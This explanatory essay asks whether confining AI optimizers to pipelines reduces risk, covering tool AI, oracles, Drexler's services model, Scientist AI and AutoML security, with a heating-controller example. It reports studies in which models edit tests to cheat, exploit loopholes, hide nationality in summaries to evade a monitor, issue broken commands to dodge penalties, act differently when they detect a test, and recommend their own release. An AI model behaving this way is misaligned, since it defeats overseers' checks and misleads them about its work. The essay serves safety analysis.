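# Does keeping an autonomous optimizer away from direct contact with the world reduce risk?

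## The proposal to confine an optimizer to a pipeline

An optimizer is a process that searches among options for those that score highest on some measure. Route planners, chess programs and the training procedures behind language models are all optimizers. Some researchers who worry about very capable artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed keeping the most powerful optimizers out of direct contact with the world. Such an optimizer could search, design, predict or train other systems, but people or other software would take every action that followed. The proposal has taken several forms since the early 2010s, all of which assume that an optimizer is safer if it cannot act.

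### A heating controller, from search to use

A hypothetical firm sells heating controllers to schools. Each controller is a small program that reads temperatures and the time of day and sets the boiler and valves. The firm's design software writes these programs. It includes a simulator of a school building, which engineers have fitted to last winter's sensor records. The software never operates a real boiler.

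The software generates a few thousand candidate controllers, runs each one through a simulated winter, and computes

score = −(E + λD)

Here E is the energy used, in kilowatt-hours, and D measures how cold the classrooms get during school hours, in degree-hours below 20 °C (one hour at 19 °C counts as one). The engineers choose the weight λ, which sets how many kilowatt-hours it is worth using to avoid one degree-hour of cold. With λ = 50, a controller that uses 40,000 kWh and leaves 100 degree-hours of cold scores −45,000. One that uses 38,000 kWh and leaves 120 degree-hours gets a higher score, −44,000. The software discards the low scorers, makes variations on the rest, and simulates again. After a fixed number of rounds, it stops and returns one program.

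That program is the product, which is whatever the search produces for use. In other settings the product could be a trained model, a trading strategy, a proof or a plain answer. The score is the measured quantity that the search raises. It stands in for what the designers want (warm children, low bills) but is never quite the same thing. Before anyone uses the product, it must pass checks called gates. The engineers might run it on weather from a winter that the search never saw, read its code, and try it in one school for two weeks. The pipeline is the whole chain from data and search to finished product. An upstream optimizer only makes or selects things for others to use and takes no action outside the pipeline.

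Direct contact means the ability to act on the world and observe the results while running. The finished controller does both continuously, but the design software can do neither. When the optimizer is confined, the system therefore still acts on the world, but through a different program, usually a smaller one, which engineers can freeze and test before it runs.

### What the main versions forbid

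*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the oracle, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. This restricts the system's output but not its intelligence or goals. An oracle could be superintelligent and have badly flawed goals, so the paper focuses on methods of controlling it and the problems with those methods. It concludes that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

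Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this picture was wrong. His alternative, tool AI, came out of a 2011 discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky explained the idea more fully in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on AI risk. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. His model for tool AI is Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and traffic and displays the best one, and the driver can ignore it.

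Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent with two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A. A tool instead summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that would do well on P, without executing anything. It also works from a fixed D. If more data would help, the tool can propose a way to collect it, and people decide whether to do so. Karnofsky allowed for a small set of safe, pre-approved queries, and for more autonomy as people gain experience with the tool. On this view a tool, unlike a confined agent, has no motives, so there is no reason to expect trickery, although it may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. Karnofsky concluded that a general AI in tool mode would be "far more safe" than the same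 AI in agent mode.

*Tools versus agents*, a reply, illustrates the benefit of the display step with an example. An AI asked to prevent human suffering might come up with two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. An agent carries out whichever plan scores higher, while a tool shows both and lets a person pick. This is a real protection, but only to the extent that the person can tell a bad plan from a good one, which is easy here and much harder with ten thousand lines of control code.

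Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, drew the boundary around a process instead of a single system. In this model, "comprehensive AI services", automated research and development produces many task-focused systems, and development stays separate from application. A translation service does not need to contain the systems that built it, and a stable product with a definite purpose can be tested extensively before release. The model allows agents as one class of product, but it excludes a single system that acts in the world while rebuilding itself. Drexler's account of engineering design is close to the heating example. Software generates, simulates and scores candidates, designs that survive screening go into use, and experience from use informs later designs. Drexler also expected selection within the pipeline to disfavor off-task activity, because it reduces efficiency.

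Drexler's statement that fast development loops "need not have direct effects on the world" applies only to basic research on algorithms, training methods and components. It doesn't cover a heating controller, which is an application. Drexler wrote that application development will typically affect the human world directly, and that many applications will need extensive human involvement.

The most recent of the four versions is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into three "pillars": intelligence, affordances (the scope for acting on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would deal with most of that risk. Scientist AI aims to remove goal-directedness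 and also reduces affordances as a backup. A world model generates causal theories that explain the data. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. Nothing carries over from one query to the next. The training objective depends on a static data set, not on what happens after an answer is given.

The confined optimizer is different in each of these designs. With an oracle or a tool, it is the system that produces the answers. In Drexler's model, it is the development process, which produces whole working systems. Scientist AI has two levels. Training searches over the settings of a neural network to produce a predictor, and the predictor then produces probabilities. One level can be confined while another has a good deal of freedom. For example, a company might connect a model to its email even though the model was trained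 in careful isolation.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The argument that an optimizer is safe because it is confined can rest on any of three claims. The first is that the optimizer cannot act directly on the world. The second is that it has no incentive to influence the world, meaning that nothing in how people score or train it rewards such influence. The third is that its products are safe to use. The heating firm can fully satisfy the first claim while failing on the other two.

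An optimizer that never acts on the world directly can still design an unsafe product. In many schools the boiler also heats a tank of water for taps and showers. Suppose the controller sets the tank temperature too, while the score still counts only energy and cold classrooms. Holding the tank at 40 °C instead of the usual 60 °C saves fuel without making any classroom colder, so a competent search will find that setting. But Legionella, the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, multiply in water at about 40 °C. The design software has done well by its score and has still produced a controller that could put people in hospital. The test on an unseen winter would not catch this because it uses the same score, though an engineer reading the code might.

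The claim about incentives can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the firm stops trusting its simulator and instead compares several versions of the design software each spring by the gas bills of the schools that used their controllers. It keeps the version with the lowest bills, provided that the classroom thermometers stayed at 20 °C. The software still only writes programs, but each version is now kept or discarded according to its effects on real buildings, and any effect that lowers the gas bill counts in its favor. A controller can lower the gas bill by leaving the staff room so cold that teachers plug in electric heaters. After a few years, the firm may have selected software that is good at shifting costs from the gas bill to the electricity bill. This can happen without anyone planning it and without the software containing a plan, because "incentive" here means what the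 selection rewards.

A system can act directly on the world without being dangerous. A thermostat does, and it is harmless because it can do very few things.

Much of the early argument between supporters and critics is easier to follow if the claims are kept separate. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, which predates Karnofsky's critique, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that a powerful optimization process that does not share human values is frightening even if it only answers questions. Karnofsky replied that this did not apply to the tool idea, because a tool has no wants and so no reason to deceive. His point is about incentives, and it seems right as far as it goes, since nothing in the hot-water case involves deception. But the controller is still dangerous because a strong search found the best option by a measure that left something out, and removing motives from the search does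 not correct that omission.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, who proposed Scientist AI, acknowledge that a user could exploit the system to design a bioweapon, or could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having other software carry out the answers. The follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), offers a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous goals, but does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls on the wider system.

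### A strong thesis and a weak one

The strong thesis is that an optimizer will cause no serious harm as long as it stays confined. One clear case of an optimizer that stayed inside its pipeline, but whose product did serious damage in use, would refute this. The hot-water controller is only a thought experiment, so it shows that confinement does not guarantee safety, but not how often real pipelines fail this way. None of the four proposals asserts the strong thesis in full, though phrases like "safe by design" can lead readers to believe something close to it.

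The weak thesis is that confinement lowers risk, other things equal. A failed product is no evidence against that, since the same optimizer might have done worse with its hands on the boiler. The relevant evidence is comparative. Let A be the expected harm from actions that an optimizer in direct contact would take itself, L the expected harm from leaks in the confinement, and ΔP the change in harm from products and answers that results from confining the optimizer. Confinement then lowers risk when

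A > L + ΔP

"Other things equal" means setting ΔP to zero, and the weak thesis is then hard to deny for any reasonably solid wall. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a survey of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, gives the basic reason. It locates the tendency to misbehave in the underlying language model, but whether that tendency turns into harmful action depends on the agent's tools. An agent without a tool for sending money, for example, cannot send money to a thief.

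In practice, ΔP may well not be zero. An optimizer that has no contact with a real building gets no correction from one, so its products may have faults that contact would have exposed early and easily. People may also check a product less carefully, or install it in more places, because they trust the optimizer's isolation. Evidence against the weak thesis would therefore come from comparing two versions of a system, similar in capability and task, one confined and one not, and finding that the confined version led to as much harm or more. Clean comparisons are rare because a decision to confine a system also tends to change how people build, test and use it.

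### How effects get out

The optimizer's widest route to the world is through products. If the firm sells one boiler controller to 3,000 schools, a single flaw reaches all of them and could cause failures on the same cold morning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a system of limited cognitive ability can become highly consequential through wide deployment or a critical role.

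An optimizer can also affect the world through people who read its answers, even if nobody installs anything. If the design software recommends closing the east wing in January and the head teacher closes it, the software has affected the school. Drexler accepted that oracles inevitably affect the world through their clients' actions, which makes the distinction between oracle and agent less clear. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and classes an oracle that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text, with less bandwidth and less control than other agents. That description fits the weak thesis, since less bandwidth is a real reduction, but it is awkward for the strong one. Advice can also change the outcome it was meant to inform, which *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists among the basic difficulties with oracles.

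When the firm refits its simulator to this winter's records, it uses data from buildings that its own controllers have been running. If the controllers held every classroom at 20 °C, the new data contain almost nothing about how a classroom behaves at 14 °C, so the next designs will rely on guesses about that temperature. The optimizer still has no live connection to any building, but over several winters its designs affect how the buildings run, and the resulting records affect its later designs.

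Finally, the isolation may be poor. Candidate controllers are programs that the firm has to run on a computer to score. If that computer shares a network with the one that updates the schools' boilers, the isolation depends on the network settings. People also remove isolation on purpose. An engineer who has approved two hundred designs in a row without finding a fault will be tempted to let the next one install itself overnight, and the design software can then act on schools with a delay of a few hours. *From AGI to ASI* describes economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver toward autonomy. A company may also keep a model from the public while giving it broad access to the company's own code and computers, which protects customers but leaves the company exposed.

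## What separation prevents and what it costs

Even imperfect separation prevents some accidents completely. *How are AI agents used?* recounts cases in which working AI agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and traces them to tools for irreversible actions such as running code and changing databases. An isolated optimizer that made the same mistake would have produced a bad script, which someone would still have had to run. Isolation also weakens a common attack in which a criminal plants instructions on a web page for any agent that reads it. The planted text can't make an isolated system act, though the system can still mislead the person who reads its output.

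### Time to look, and the option of throwing the product away

Suppose a connected optimizer runs a school's boiler and changes a setting every ten seconds. If the caretaker needs an hour to reach the boiler room, the optimizer makes 360 changes before anyone can stop it. Knight Capital had the same problem with fast automated trading. A confined optimizer may search just as fast, but the boiler's settings don't change until a person installs the result, and that person can take a week to do so.

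The week of review is useful because rejecting a heating controller wastes only some computing time, whereas installing a bad one can let a school's pipes freeze and ruin its ceiling. The protection depends on how many dangerous designs the reviewers catch. If 1% of designs are dangerous and reviewers catch nine in ten of those, the risk per installed design falls to about 0.1%. If they approve everything, the risk stays at 1% and the review only delays installation by a week.

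### Tactics that depend on feedback

Confinement also stops an optimizer from adjusting its tactics to live results. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes one danger of such adjustment, in-context reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in unintended ways while it is running rather than during training. Newer experiments give some idea of how much feedback adds.

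*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the automated tests for standard programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions. A model could then pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing an object that counts as equal to anything. On one set of real software repairs, averaged over the models, allowing repeated submissions with feedback on failures raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%.

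So feedback made the models more useful but also more likely to cheat, though most of the cheating happened without it. Access to the tests had a much larger effect. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the ordinary tasks fell too. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored ordinary performance, but some kinds of cheating remained possible. Giving GPT-5 the option to stop and call for a human, which requires no isolation, cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. These are 2025 models, and the exact rates will have changed since.

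Longer runs give a model more chances to find a loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games. The setup included a loophole that involved the hidden solution, and three of the five models used it. They often found it only after several games, including both wins and losses, and then almost always used it again. Testing the models on one game at a time would have missed much of this. The result supports designs such as Scientist AI, in which nothing carries over between queries.

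The most informative comparison is in Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, because it holds the supervision fixed and varies only what training optimizes. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, picks each action to maximize

reward now + expected later rewards

The alternative, called MONA, picks it to maximize

reward now + approval now

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will prove, made without seeing what the step led to. The system can still follow long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

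In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored well on those but badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs. In another task, the model summarized loan applications and accepted or rejected them based on the summaries. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer while cash flow did so only 70% of the time, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

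Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer with a frozen copy of the decision-making model. They gave it each summary and rewarded the summary according to the decision that followed, and the coded summaries came back. Everything ran in a simulation with no real loans, so isolating the computer would not have prevented this. The result depended on whether outcomes reached the training signal, as they do when the heating firm selects its software by gas bills. The experiments used small, artificial tasks, and MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing the expected answers directly into the program.

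A simulated public can create the same incentive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Separation from the market therefore offers little protection when the pipeline contains a good enough simulation of it.

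Designers can restrict feedback without cutting it off. In *EdgeBench* (2026), agents submit work repeatedly and receive scores. On a fluid dynamics problem, a lookup table scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that used physics scored 0.165. The researchers responded by pooling or withholding feedback that could reveal hidden answers, limiting the number of submissions, and imposing waiting periods. A coarse score once a day gives an optimizer much less information to exploit than a detailed score every second.

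### What the optimizer never finds out

Separation also prevents a system from learning that its product has failed. Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this makes a confined system less capable, and in some ways less safe. Most data come from routine use, in which competent people avoid the worst mistakes, so the data contain few examples of disasters or how to respond to them. A system trained only on such data may behave well until something unusual happens and then fail badly. An agent that can experiment will find these gaps because it can seek out situations the data rarely cover.

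An optimizer that can choose what to try also needs far less data. Suppose the heating firm wants the lowest radiator temperature that keeps a classroom warm on a freezing day, and knows only that it lies between 30 and 62 °C. An optimizer that chooses each test can try the midpoint and halve the range every time, so five tests narrow it to one degree. With old records taken at random temperatures, the firm would need about sixty to do as well. In general, the number of tests needed for precision ε grows like log(1/ε) when the optimizer chooses them and like 1/ε when it does not.

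This is a strong argument for interaction, but only partly an argument for contact with the world. Many of Branwen's examples concern choices inside the pipeline, such as which training examples to use, how long to compute, and how to design the network. One example is AlphaGo, the Go program that learned from human games and then surpassed human players by playing against itself. It could do that without contact with the world because the rules of Go make a perfect simulator. The heating firm does not need to connect its optimizer either. The software can propose the five tests and an engineer can run them, which takes five cold mornings and some of the engineer's time.

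The difficulty is greatest where nobody has a good simulator, and people are especially hard to simulate. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its model Composer partly on how real users respond. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the user is harder to simulate than the user's computer. Their system collects responses, updates the model, runs tests, and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, edits were 2.28% more likely to survive in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An earlier Cursor autocomplete model, trained similarly, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

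Training on live users also led to reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues regard reward hacking as a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with, because a real user who needs working code will notice cheating that would just raise the model's score in a simulation. That is plausible for failures users can see. But Cursor caught the excessive questions because its staff were monitoring how often the model made edits, and a confined pipeline could use the same check.

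Simulation can also weaken the inspection that separation is supposed to allow. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor engineer Federico Cassano says that models sometimes work out that they are in a fake environment and try tricks there that they do not use in production. If models behave differently in simulation and production, reviewers learn less from careful testing in simulation than they think.

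### Why users connect it anyway

Branwen also argues on economic grounds that the better an optimizer is, the more its owner gains by removing the person who reviews its work. Suppose software takes nine hours to produce a design and a person takes one hour to review it. If the software becomes a hundred times faster, the whole job falls from ten hours to about 65 minutes, and review takes up more than 90% of that time. However fast the software gets, the hour of review keeps the job from ever becoming more than ten times faster.

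Reviewers may also come to contribute little. Branwen cites "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. The case for removing people is easier to make in chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A reviewer who knows that schools need hot water at 60 °C contributes something missing from the score, even if the search gets faster.

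Demand has nonetheless gone the way Branwen expected. *How are AI agents used?* found that tools for taking action, rather than reading or analyzing data, rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. According to The Decoder, new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it work without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more autonomy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the labs are trying to build agents because their users want them.

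A planning tool might recommend its own release. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical tool that must find the best plan using its owner's resources. The tool itself may be the most capable of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could reach this plan without any desire for freedom, as long as its search includes the option. The owner can rule the option out, but must then accept a plan that scores lower.

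Having a person approve each of an agent's actions is not necessarily safer than having software screen them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that software screening led to fewer harmful actions than asking the user for permission. Anthropic was assessing its own product, using sessions that its safety system had flagged. The agent acts directly in both modes, so the finding is stronger evidence against relying on tired human approvers than against separation.

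### Learning from use without live control

Drexler addresses the learning problem by separating the use of a product from its improvement. In his example, self-driving cars send their experience to a central developer instead of learning individually. The developer trains new software on all of it and can test the result before release. With N cars on the road, experience accumulates N times as fast. If the developer promptly corrects each new error, the chance that any particular car is the first to encounter it is at most about 1/N. The optimizer still learns from failures, but only after a delay and through a channel that people can inspect. Cursor's five-hour cycle roughly follows this pattern, and its history of tricks suggests that the delay and the tests reduce the problem without removing the incentive to use them.

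Drexler concedes that missile defense and high-frequency trading reward fast decisions, and that competition will push people to automate them. In long-term strategy, he argues, people have time to choose, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He also argues that people can set goals for research and monitor it from outside the development loop without slowing it. Taking part in the loop may cause delays, but it is optional. This argument covers only basic research, though, and the lack of a reviewer does the most harm in applications.

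Drexler also offers a way to get good advice without rewarding manipulation. Suppose plan X would save a school 10,000 kWh a year but the head teacher has only a 40% chance of accepting it, while plan Y would save 6,000 kWh and has a 90% chance. An adviser scored on results compares expected savings of 4,000 and 5,400 kWh and recommends Y. It can raise its score by exaggerating Y's merits, which makes acceptance more likely. An adviser scored on results *if the advice is followed* compares 10,000 with 6,000 and recommends X. It gains nothing by exaggerating, because the chance of acceptance doesn't affect its score. The head teacher may still turn X down. As with MONA, the protection comes from what the score leaves out. It could be lost if developers favor advice that people like over advice that helps them, and Drexler expects competition for users to tempt them to do so.

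### One design, a thousand copies

Confinement makes it natural to finish a single design and copy it, which changes how failures are distributed. Suppose a thousand schools each use a separately built heating agent, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault. On average, ten will be faulty, with a standard deviation of about three, and the chance that all thousand are faulty is negligible.

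Now suppose that all thousand agents use copies of one design, with the same 1% chance of a fault. The expected number of faulty agents is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none is faulty and a 1% chance that all are. If local engineers can repair fifty heating systems in a day, they can easily cope with about ten failures, but if all thousand fail, 950 schools have no heating that night.

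Real systems usually fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between faults in any two agents, the variance in the number of faulty agents is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of agents and p is the chance of a fault in each. With n = 1,000 and p = 1%, a correlation of just 0.05 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 22. Buying from twenty suppliers may therefore give less protection than it appears to if they all built on the same language model. *How are AI agents used?* raises this concern about agents in direct contact with the world, since one bad update to a shared model could cause failures in many places at once. Drexler relies on diverse, independent systems to check one another's work, and shared origins weaken that protection too.

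Copying also has a large advantage, because the firm can spend its entire inspection budget on one design. If a thorough review catches nine faults in ten, a single review cuts the chance of the thousand-school failure from 1% to 0.1% and the expected number of faulty agents from ten to one. Getting the same improvement with separately built agents would take a thousand reviews. If a fault shows up in one school before the rest, the firm can also fix every other copy in response. This doesn't help with a fault that appears only on the coldest morning of the year, because all the schools would fail at about the same time.

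Confinement lowers risk when A > L + ΔP, and separation mainly reduces A, the harm the optimizer would do by its own actions. It prevents the optimizer from acting at machine speed and makes it harder for it to adapt its tactics to live results, although training on outcomes can restore much of that adaptation. The number of copies and the correlation between their failures belong to ΔP, the change in harm from products. Separation does not determine either one, because a company can copy a connected agent just as easily. Reversibility depends on whether the product has been released. The firm can delete a bad controller before release. Afterward it can recall the software, but it cannot undo the flooding of a classroom or take back bad advice a head teacher has already heard.

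## AutoML and the properties its scores do not measure

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software chooses a model's design, settings or training procedure. Microsoft, Google and IBM offer versions of it. An AutoML system is an upstream optimizer that works from stored data and returns a model. Researchers have examined these models in detail, so AutoML provides some of the best evidence on ΔP.

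### How a run works

Suppose the heating firm wants a model that uses a boiler's sensor readings to predict whether it will break down within a week. The firm has 12,000 labeled records from past winters and uses 6,000 for training, 3,600 for validation and 2,400 for a held-out test on cases the search never saw.

Engineers first define the search space, which is everything the software may vary. It might include the type of model, the number of layers, the size of each training step, and the method for filling in missing sensor readings. One complete set of choices is a candidate. The software trains the candidate on the training records by adjusting the model's internal numbers, or weights, until its predictions fit. It then calculates the validation score, which is how often the trained model is right on the validation records. The software repeats this for hundreds or thousands of candidates,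 picking them at random or using earlier scores to decide what to try next. It selects the candidate with the highest score, and the engineers run it on the held-out test.

Neural architecture search applies the same procedure to the layout of a neural network. Its objective has two levels:

minimize L_val(w\*(α), α) over designs α

where w\*(α) is the w that minimizes L_train(w, α)

Here α is the design, w is its weights, and L is the loss, a measure of error. The inner level fits one design's weights to the training data. The outer level compares the fitted designs by their loss on the validation data. Because the search uses the validation data to choose a design, it can overfit the design to that data, just as training can overfit the weights to the training data.

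Solving the inner level exactly would mean training every design to completion, which takes too much computation. DARTS, a popular search method, instead puts all the possible operations into one large network, gives each an adjustable share, and takes a single training step on the weights before each adjustment to the shares. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest shares. DARTS therefore evaluates designs long before they are fully trained.

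### Why the winning score is too high

A validation score is a noisy measurement. If a model is right 90% of the time, its score on 3,600 random records has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 3,600), or 0.5 percentage points. For candidate i, write

scoreᵢ = μ + tᵢ + eᵢ

where μ is the average accuracy of all the candidates, tᵢ is the amount by which candidate i is really better than average, and eᵢ is luck. Suppose t and e are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner of a 1,000-candidate search appears about 2.3 points better than average.

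A high score is evidence of both quality and luck, and the expected split depends on the two variances:

expected t = (score − μ) × σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₑ²)

With equal variances, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is real, about 1.15 points, and the other half is luck. The best candidate's true quality is about 1.6 points above average, so the search also missed roughly half a point.

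The search is still useful if the firm would otherwise have used an average candidate, but it does harm if the winner replaces a better model. Suppose the firm's current model, which uses default settings that engineers have refined for years, is actually 1.5 points above the average candidate. The winner appears to beat it by 0.8 points but is actually about 0.35 points worse.

A longer search exaggerates the winner's accuracy more, though the effect grows slowly. The best of a million candidates would appear 3.4 points above average, and 1.7 of those points would be luck. More validation data helps a good deal. Four times as many records would halve the noise, and the winner of the original search would then appear 1.8 points above average, of which about 1.45 would be real. A held-out test gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy, but it cannot by itself fix a bad choice. The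 same arithmetic applies to trading strategies chosen by their results on past prices.

Analysts can easily undercount the candidates they compare. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who experiment with ways of cleaning their data are also tuning their models, often without realizing it. An analyst who tries twenty models on each of ten versions of the data has compared 200 candidates.

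### How often tuning does harm

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often a search ends with a worse choice than one it had already made. Hyperparameters are the settings fixed before training, and the incumbent is the candidate with the best validation score so far. Each new incumbent looks better than the last, but its true error on new cases may be higher. They define overtuning as

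(true error of the current incumbent) − (lowest true error of any incumbent so far)

Relative overtuning is overtuning divided by the largest improvement over the first setting. Suppose the first setting has an error of 10%, a later incumbent has 8%, and the final one has 9%. Overtuning is one percentage point and relative overtuning is 0.5, because the search has lost half of what it had gained. A relative value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first setting. Overtuning differs from the gap between validation and test results, which can be large and still do no harm if it affects all candidates equally.

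Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed tuning records from seven earlier studies, covering many data sets and types of model. They found no overtuning in about 60% of runs, and in 70% the search lost less than a tenth of its gain. In about 10%, the selected setting generalized worse than the default or the first one tried. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs where tuning barely improved the test result at any point, because dividing by a tiny improvement gives meaningless numbers. Tuning could still have done harm in those runs, so the 10% figure does not apply to all tuning.

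The rate also varied widely between studies. One showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than 15% of runs ended worse than they began. To find out why, Schneider and colleagues analyzed 14,400 random searches of 500 candidates each. Other things equal, using 5,000 records instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Longer searches also raised the odds, but the effect leveled off.

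The most reliable remedy was repeated cross-validation, in which every record takes a turn in the validation set. The most thorough version cut the odds by almost 40%, but it requires training each candidate 25 times. In an earlier study, setting aside extra records just for choosing the winner made results worse because it left less data for the search.

Bayesian optimization uses past scores to predict which candidates are worth trying. Compared with random search, it made overtuning slightly more common but considerably milder, and one of the two Bayesian methods tested also found settings that did better on new data. This suggests that a stronger search does not always exploit its score more harmfully.

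Other studies suggest that selection error is usually a small problem when there is plenty of data. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) let the search choose settings on the test data, which standard practice forbids. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, with 30 candidates in each search. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, using the test data gained nothing in 48% of runs, nearly always because the search without it had picked the same candidate. The advantage was detectable on every benchmark, but for 20 of 24 combinations of network and benchmark it was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs, and the ranking of networks barely changed. Thirty candidates is a short search, although a check with 100 candidates on one network gave similar results. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using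 Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test results also improved together in searches of 200 steps.

The problem is worse when the validation set is small, as it often is for software that rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a run that compared nine sets of instructions on 100 questions. The observed gain was 1.3 points, but luck alone would typically make the best of nine appear 2.6 points better. In another run, the one edit the software accepted gained 0.8 points on the validation questions and lost 6.2 on the test questions. One of the same optimizers did, though, raise the score on held-out mathematics problems by 7.6 points.

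### Designs that were easy to train and easy to attack

Extra validation data cannot help with a property the score does not measure. Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, found an example in the small image classifiers of the time. They took one network from each of ten search methods, including one that drew designs at random, and compared them with seven hand-designed networks. They trained all 17 the same way.

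The searched networks were as accurate as the hand-designed ones or slightly more so. They scored 96.7–97.2% on CIFAR-10, against 95.1–96.8% for the hand-designed networks. On a harder set of shrunken photographs, they scored 72.2–76.8%, against 62.3–73.9%. Someone choosing by accuracy would probably have picked a searched network.

Pang and colleagues then attacked the networks. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the network misclassifies it. On CIFAR-10, these attacks succeeded against the searched networks more than 90% of the time when the target was the class the network ranked second, and more than 75% of the time when it was the class the network ranked least likely. The hand-designed networks were consistently harder to attack.

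Networks found by different search methods also tended to fail on the same images. Out of 1,000 images, over 300 fooled seven of the searched networks, while fewer than ten fooled all seven hand-designed ones.

Other attacks showed a similar pattern. An attacker who planted a hidden trigger could make most of the searched networks misclassify nearly any CIFAR-10 image containing it, while reducing their accuracy on normal images by less than three points. An attacker could also copy the searched networks more easily than the hand-designed ones by sending them images and recording the answers. It was generally easier to tell whether a particular image had been in the searched networks' training data, although the hand-designed networks also leaked this information on the harder dataset.

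The proposed cause is that methods such as DARTS save computing time by judging designs early in training, which favors designs that learn quickly. Training adjusts a network's weights by following the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and a network learns quickly when its gradients reliably show how to reduce the loss. An attacker can also follow gradients, by adjusting an image's pixels instead of the weights. Before training, gradients varied between examples over a hundred times more in the hand-designed networks than in the searched ones. The selected designs also tended to be wide and shallow, with many skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged and make gradients easier to follow.

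On this account, the weakness came from both the way the search estimated accuracy and the omission of security. Pang and colleagues tested this explanation by altering DARTS. They ran five training steps instead of one before evaluating each design, which produced deeper structures, and they replaced skip connections with ordinary operations. The table gives the attackers' success rates on CIFAR-10.

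| Version of DARTS | Evasion, second-choice class | Evasion, least likely class | Hidden trigger | Accuracy lost when planting the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 2.7 points |
| Deeper structure | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 4.6 points |
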